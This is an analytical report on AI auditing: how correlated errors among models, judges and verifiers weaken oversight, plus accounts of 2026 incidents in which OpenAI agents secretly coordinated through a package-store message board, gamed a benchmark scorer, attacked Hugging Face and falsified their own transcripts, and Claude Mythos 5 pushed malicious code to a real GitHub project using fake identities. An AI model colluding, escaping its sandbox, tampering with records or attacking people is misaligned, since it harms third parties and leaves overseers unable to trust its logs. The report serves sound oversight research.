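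Some tools that helped on AuditBench's easy models did harm on its hard ones. This gives reason to doubt another defence of planted flaws, that they are good enough for comparing auditors even if the absolute rates are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking that each model still behaves normally apart from its flaw, and blending it partway back towards the original if it doesn't.

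## Programs and models that fail on the same cases

Planted flaws show how often one auditor misses problems, but not whether a verifier would miss the same ones. An early large test of this question used ordinary computer programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program separately. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

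The students worked from one specification and could consult reference books but not one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set might have filtered out a mistake that many programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

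Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment.

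Knight and Leveson tested whether the programs failed independently. They took the difference between the observed and expected numbers of joint failures and divided it by the standard deviation that independence would produce. The result was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

Of the 45 faults found in the programs, about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but can give a different one when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

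All the common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' shared classrooms don't explain why the programs failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program also failed on all of those cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

The result was unwelcome to supporters of N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and accepts the majority's output. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students blamed casual classroom programming and weak testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

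Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of cases, lower than any rate published from the UCLA experiments. They found no evidence that the UCLA study their critics cited had tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested independence on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected it.

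The critics had also counted faults, and found very few identical ones in their own programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* supports them to some extent. In another set of 20 programs, fewer than 12 per cent of 61 faults were correlated, and most of those were trivial. But Knight and Leveson had found that faults in different parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. That seems a good answer, because a vote between versions, like a comparison of two passes in an audit, goes wrong when both fail together, whatever the reason.

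Nobody had shown by experiment whether a stricter process would reduce joint failures. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small problem, and they accepted that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment could justify assuming independence for aircraft and other systems that must almost never fail.

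### The same specification, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

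Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The failures matched in 65 per cent of pairs from the same coding tool (34 of 52) and 55 per cent of pairs from different tools (87 of 158), so changing the tool helped only a little.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle will sometimes contain them. Programs in all three languages contained this mistake.

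Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures. Without it, single programs average about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one version makes, but it cannot remove the circle mistake when two of the three versions share it.

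### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have more in common than students do, including much of their training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It starts with the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions, which is the chance that the models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. It then allows for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

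similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and every question has four options. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent. If they instead agree on 90 per cent of questions, their similarity is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

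Goel and colleagues used the measure to study nine judge models, which marked the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which could explain part of the link because accurate models tend to resemble one another. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

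An auditor who uses a different model as the judge may still get biased grades. Without an answer key, the judge relies on its own idea of the correct answer, so it will tend to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This bias can arise even if the judge doesn't recognize the style of a related model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models chose at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer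 to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, and a shared architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer added 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge gives no credit for a right answer that it marks as wrong. This is a problem for any audit that uses an older, trusted model to check a newer one.

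Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Two strong models can still be wrong together less often than two weak ones. By the joint-miss formula, two models that are each wrong 40 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 23 per cent of cases. If each is wrong only 10 per cent of the time and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent. But when one of the stronger models is wrong, the other is also wrong 55 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the weaker pair, so the stronger verifier in this example is barely better at catching its partner's mistakes.

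### Newer models and larger panels

More recent models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent) wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail, so an auditor with a large panel of models has to measure that rate directly.

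Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A wrong answer in the key would also make all 67 models look wrong on that problem. Given the errors in MedCalc-Bench, it would be sensible to check the key's answers to those 17 problems before attributing all the failures to the models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much information a panel of judges really contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If k judges have an average error correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

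effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers.

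The difficulty of the items, the cause of shared failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model, seems to explain only a small part of the panel's shortfall. When Kohli sorted the items by how much people had disagreed about them, this accounted for only 7 per cent of the shortfall, or 14 per cent with a finer sorting. Some items seem to be hard for the models but not for people, so a person may not be able to guess which cases a panel will get wrong together. Some of these errors are questions of interpretation, though, and a common one was to see a contradiction where most people did not.

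### What a verifier from another family adds

Using a verifier from another developer is a popular remedy and easy to adopt. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much it helps in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. To compare families, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity with two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers. The table compares their correlations with those Chen found in a smaller pool of 15 models.

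| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | – | – |

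In every test, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, but this barely changed how many false claims got past both models. With the second probe, slightly more false claims got past pairs from different families than pairs from the same family.

The joint-miss formula shows why. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15 per cent of false claims, that share falls to 6.8 per cent. A developer that replaces a good verifier with a weaker one from another family may therefore lose more from the drop in accuracy than it gains from the lower correlation. The share that both accepted varied from 0.5 to 29 per cent between pairs, so measuring a particular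 pair is far more useful than looking up who made the models.

These open models judged prepared claims. A verifier that reads another model's own argument might do better or worse, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors are more correlated in that situation.

Auditors can also choose models by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file compressor. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. The researchers adjusted for the answers' length and the characters in them. On all ten benchmarks tested, pairs of models with less shared structure gave the same wrong answers less often. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen this way produced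 about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups. The improvement is modest, but the method needs no answer key and works on models whose developers reveal nothing about them.

### Agreement between GPT and Claude agents

*AutoAnalysis* provides an example of cross-family checking, in which Claude Fable 5.1 audited the decisions of GPT agents by rechecking a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Claude agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions made from titles and abstracts, where the disagreements were borderline cases, and with 83 per cent of those made from full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations and sample sizes that the GPT agents had extracted.

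These percentages are less impressive than they sound because most papers didn't qualify. The GPT agents kept only 2,403 of 15,495 papers at the first stage and 420 of those 2,403 at the next. An auditor that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with them about 84 per cent of the time at the first stage and 83 per cent at the next. There is no reason to think that Claude did this, but the agreement rates alone couldn't rule it out.

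Even without this problem, a high agreement rate would not show that the agents were accurate. Agreement of 90 per cent on 30 papers means that they agreed on 27. If both were right about all 27, the GPT agent made at most three mistakes. But if they shared a misunderstanding of the criteria and were both wrong about six of the 27, it made at least six mistakes with the same agreement rate. The samples are also small. By the rule of three, finding no faulty paper among 30 is still consistent with errors in up to about 10 per cent of papers.

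The researchers who built the system also point out that models from different families may make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits. They checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but treat this only as a sanity check.

### False consensus among medical agents

Checkers can also lose their independence by talking to one another. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied six systems in which AI agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. An automated auditor monitored 14,400 cases without interfering.

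In 98 per cent of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. The auditor counted a case if this happened even once, so the figure doesn't mean the discussions were only repetition. More worryingly, in 29 per cent of cases the final answer gave undue weight to an agent's assigned role. This became more common as discussion continued, rising from 35 per cent of first attempts at a joint answer to 69 per cent of third attempts. In 5 per cent of cases, a mistaken consensus suppressed a correct minority view. The discussions often failed to improve accuracy, and when a single model was already strong, many groups did worse than that model.

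Some of these figures are less certain than they look. Medical experts checked the auditor on 400 judgements, half of which it had flagged. Forty-eight of the 200 flags were false alarms, and the auditor had missed failures in six of the 200 unflagged judgements. Zhu and colleagues report an average catch rate of 96.5 per cent, but verification bias inflates that rate for rare failures. If the same error rates applied to suppressed minority views, the auditor would have caught about 58 per cent of them.

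The broad finding still matters for staged audits, because agreement among agents is weaker evidence when they have read one another's opinions first. The AuditBench agents that investigated less after reading Petri's summaries had a similar problem. Recording every verdict before any discussion would help here too.

### People, different evidence and mechanical checks

Several studies suggest that people are more independent of one another than models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. On Kohli's measure, the people who labelled the sentences were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

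Kohli's comparison is biased in people's favour, because the majority of human labellers defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. People share misconceptions too, as the students in the 1986 experiment did. One student with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same cases as the faults of a student with none. People are probably most useful as verifiers when they have knowledge that the models lack, and least useful when they work from the models' summary.

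Giving the verifier different evidence has had mixed results. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read verdicts from models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. The whole gain came from greater accuracy, as the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. The researchers also trained a detector to pick out shared errors from the internal activity. It scored up to 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim and about 0.65 on unfamiliar ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All this evidence came from inside the models. Outside evidence, such as a network log or a patient's original record, might help more, but none of these experiments tested that.

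A mechanical check can find shared errors without relying on a model's judgment. In a simple version, Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so the check needs no answer key. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. Applied to written answers, this check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors. It missed every case in which both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, and models trained to be consistent will make more of their errors this way.

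Some subjects allow stronger mechanical checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes proof assistants, which check every step of a formal proof, and programs that test whether a proposed solution works. The survey contrasts these with ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

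Such checks can still reflect a misunderstanding by the person or AI that decides what to test. The programs with the circle mistake had all passed 200 tests. Knight and Leveson cite a later experiment in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

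Outsiders also need the right records to run a check. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had public code, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

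## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

In August 2026 three outside researchers published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's models on another company. Nearly all their evidence came from OpenAI, and they used one of OpenAI's models to read it.

The incident began on 8 July, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of the models, called agents, and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 communicated without permission, through an improvised message board in a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face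 disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and realised the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

### The terms of the investigation

METR had called in late July for independent researchers to run, or at least review, investigations of serious incidents, the news site The Decoder reported. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, would assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI had separately hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help establish what the agents had done on the two companies' networks.

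Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail. They originally had two days on OpenAI's premises, later extended to six days over three visits, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no fee but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

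The investigators spent the credits on the analysis, so the credits gave them much less reason to please OpenAI than a fee would have. But the credits also let OpenAI control how fast they could work. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million at their request. On a two-day visit, the limit affects how many questions investigators can ask. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually received averaged only a million tokens each, reading them all 12 times would take six and a half hours at the original limit and 39 minutes at the higher one.

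OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question, which was fair but likely to shift some of the blame onto the benchmark. The answer did so, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

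The other six resembled questions METR had proposed the day before the agreement. But the agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour.

It also left out OpenAI's own conduct, which turned out to matter. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Axios led with these missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks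 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Both alerts fell within the period under investigation, but the investigators had no mandate to examine how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing these warnings itself, along with an earlier one from late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. However, the investigators could not check whether OpenAI's account of the warnings was complete.

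OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the public version, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

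The investigators had one protection against this redaction right, which was to state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text does not mention. They said it had not. This makes it harder for a company to suppress a finding quietly, because readers would at least learn that something was missing. It does not protect against softer wording. OpenAI commented on drafts over about three weeks, and in response the investigators corrected mistakes and changed emphasis and tone.

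### How the investigators got the missing transcripts

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. The entries made up over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split each file into many pieces.

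In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the data or what was missing. They then asked OpenAI either to supply a much broader set of records or to let them go ahead with what they had and describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling the records would take substantial time, and invited them back to ask how it had built the existing sets.

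On that second visit, the investigators found a way to measure the gaps in the transcripts, using the message board as a second record of the same events. If the transcripts were complete, they would include one for every message's author. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the author for only three of them. OpenAI looked more closely and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

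The investigators reported the gap in their second draft, on 7 August. OpenAI then invited them back again and provided 1,196 transcripts. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from the two models in that week that mentioned the message board, rather than choosing those it considered relevant. The earlier set brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test, they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the new set. That result is consistent with a true share as low as about 95 per cent. Many transcripts also had parts missing, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board.

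The selection of transcripts and the test could both have missed an agent that communicated only by means other than the board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the investigators tested them with messages from it. The investigators also found agents exchanging files through outside services, though their searches suggested that this was a small part of the total.

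The investigators had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, the extra data showed them that it was the name of an agent that was directing the work of hundreds of others. They also discovered on that visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two visits, its report would have missed this.

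The investigators could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, but they could tell the public that their evidence was incomplete. OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. This freedom to disclose probably gave them more influence than anything else in the agreement, although OpenAI may also have wanted a better report.

### Agents that analysed agents

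If each transcript were a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all. Most transcripts were probably longer. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, for most of the analysis.

The investigators worked in stages. They ran 12 sweeps, and in each one Sol searched every transcript for a particular kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each relevant entry from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The investigators read these write-ups and checked passages where they could. They also read many of the messages themselves, along with some randomly chosen stretches of transcript.

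The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the human investigators had no time to read much of the output from several sweeps. In practice, the same model did the screening and much of the verification.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that one agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and that the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that other errors remain, and believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

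The investigators also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it made the error worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

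Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and an unreleased OpenAI research model accounted for the rest. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigating model was also among the models under investigation. This overlap matters because related models may make the same mistakes, and because a model that had helped other agents cheat might also cover for them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but they think they could have missed one. They add that reading the transcripts could have made Sol more likely to think of colluding.

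A model from another developer would probably have reduced the ordinary mistakes only a little, because models from different families often fail on the same cases. It might have done more to guard against collusion. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor, but an open model running on OpenAI's own machines could have analysed a random sample for comparison.

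Some findings depend on Sol more than others. The count of messages on the board comes from text searches. AI agents wrote many of these searches, but people can inspect their rules. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of Sol's sweeps. Some percentages also depend on the definition used. In a strict sweep, at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser sweeps gave about 50 per cent.

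Findings that something did not happen need the most caution. Sol found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to. If Sol tended to overlook or omit such cases, the people checking its output would have had little chance of noticing.

The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They therefore could not use resampling, which had helped change Anthropic's diagnosis of its own break-ins. Wijk and colleagues based their claims about the agents' motives largely on the agents' written reasoning, a kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July.

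### Records that the agents could alter

The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer and did not consider human readers. The true share is probably higher, because the search for falsification missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

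Auditors usually worry that a company will withhold or alter its records. OpenAI assured the investigators that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. That assurance is less reliable when the system under audit can change the records without the company knowing, because OpenAI could then provide false records in good faith.

The message board raises the same difficulty. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the store that held it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but had no transcripts from the final days. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board much, partly because the agents had little reason to.

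The investigators make a similar argument about the transcripts. A forgery that leaves no trace takes far more skill than a clumsy test, so if agents had progressed from one to the other, the investigators would expect to have seen some attempts of middling quality. They saw none. This argument is sensible, but it depends on Sol having recognised such attempts.

Records that the agents could not reach would be better evidence of whether the transcripts are complete. Hugging Face has published its own account of the attack, and both it and the transcripts give 13 July as the date the agents lost access. This match covers only one date, but OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face's account. Comparing the whole sequence of the attack in the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs would be a much better test.

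### Where OpenAI's report differs

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it, and checking its claims was outside their scope. But OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report and said that their work had informed its own analysis. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than if neither side had seen the other's work. For example, both found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people, but OpenAI knew the investigators' conclusion before it published.

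The disagreements are more informative. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but Wijk and colleagues think that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. METR and Redwood told Fortune that by then the agents could already generate the answer to any task, and were trying to convince the scorer that they had obtained it legitimately (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

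The evidence for this is good but not decisive. Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found 97 interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both motives. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's description is therefore more incomplete than wrong. However, the investigators had no time to check Sol's classifications carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

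The other disagreement is harder to explain. OpenAI stated that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but the investigators guessed that a scorer checking the agents' conduct would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI received their finding a week before publication, so it had a chance to explain the difference.

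Each report also includes material that the other does not. The investigators quote the agents' reasoning and messages and describe the instructions the agents had received. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out both the prompt and the messages. OpenAI discusses training, which the investigators could not examine, and found that unauthorised probing of computer systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI also gives its own figures on the impossible tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

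OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has tested this claim. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the monitors might catch this incident but still miss a different one.

### Criticism and the authors' reply

Online commenters on the investigators' report mostly praised the work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Several thought that three people with seven questions were far too few for an incident in which agents later took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. One argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn if they could not see the records of how the agents began to cooperate. Others objected to using an OpenAI model, which they thought might be tolerable now but would fail badly if models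 really were conspiring.

The most serious complaint was that OpenAI got credit for submitting to an independent investigation without giving up control. It chose the investigators, set the dates, could redact their report and could decline to invite them next time. This criticism is largely correct by the standard of institutional independence. The report still had some value, because the investigators forced a test of OpenAI's data that showed most of the relevant activity was missing. Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's own report.

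Wijk and colleagues answer that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders while a company is still working out what happened, and that OpenAI was forthcoming at an unusually busy time. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. That claim has some merit, because OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and another company may now find it harder to refuse. But the next company could also cite this investigation when it asks for a redaction right or a narrow set of dates.

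METR depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims.

Few auditors would admit to such pressure, and the admission both helps and hurts the report's credibility. Readers know which way the pressure pushed, but they cannot tell which sentences it softened. The published report still includes the falsified transcripts and the account of the incomplete data, both of which OpenAI had reason to dislike. This is some evidence that the pressure affected the wording more than the findings.

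## Two analyses of the same test runs

OpenAI's outside investigators could read only what the company gave them. In another incident that summer, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had the records before the developer did. It was testing several developers' models on its own machines when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 began to act against real people. UK AISI disclosed this on 4 August 2026, and on 23 October it and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had done it.

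The tests were 122 runs of capture-the-flag exercises, with seven models on two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour.

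Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, nine of Mythos 5 and one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

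Anthropic had some reason to look for the cause in the test, and UK AISI, which designed the test, had some reason to look for it in the model. UK AISI conceded that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had no system built to monitor the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the exercise without going out of scope, although models also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

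### UK AISI's experiments

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the GitHub run. Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", and the researchers wanted to know whether it attacked these people because it believed they were simulated.

During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider. Some copies of the model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of their actions. Other copies answered direct questions about the situation.

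With about four clarifications, the copies that answered questions said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. With all 16 clarifications, all 25 copies that continued the task still continued the attack. The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and three of 25 copies still did. With so few runs, the true share that would attack could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

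This is good evidence that a false belief was not the main cause. But the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, and the model had already begun it, so the copies may partly have been following that plan. That could explain why the result is worse than in Anthropic's September experiments, where a plain statement that the machine was real kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising harm early made attacks rarer, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

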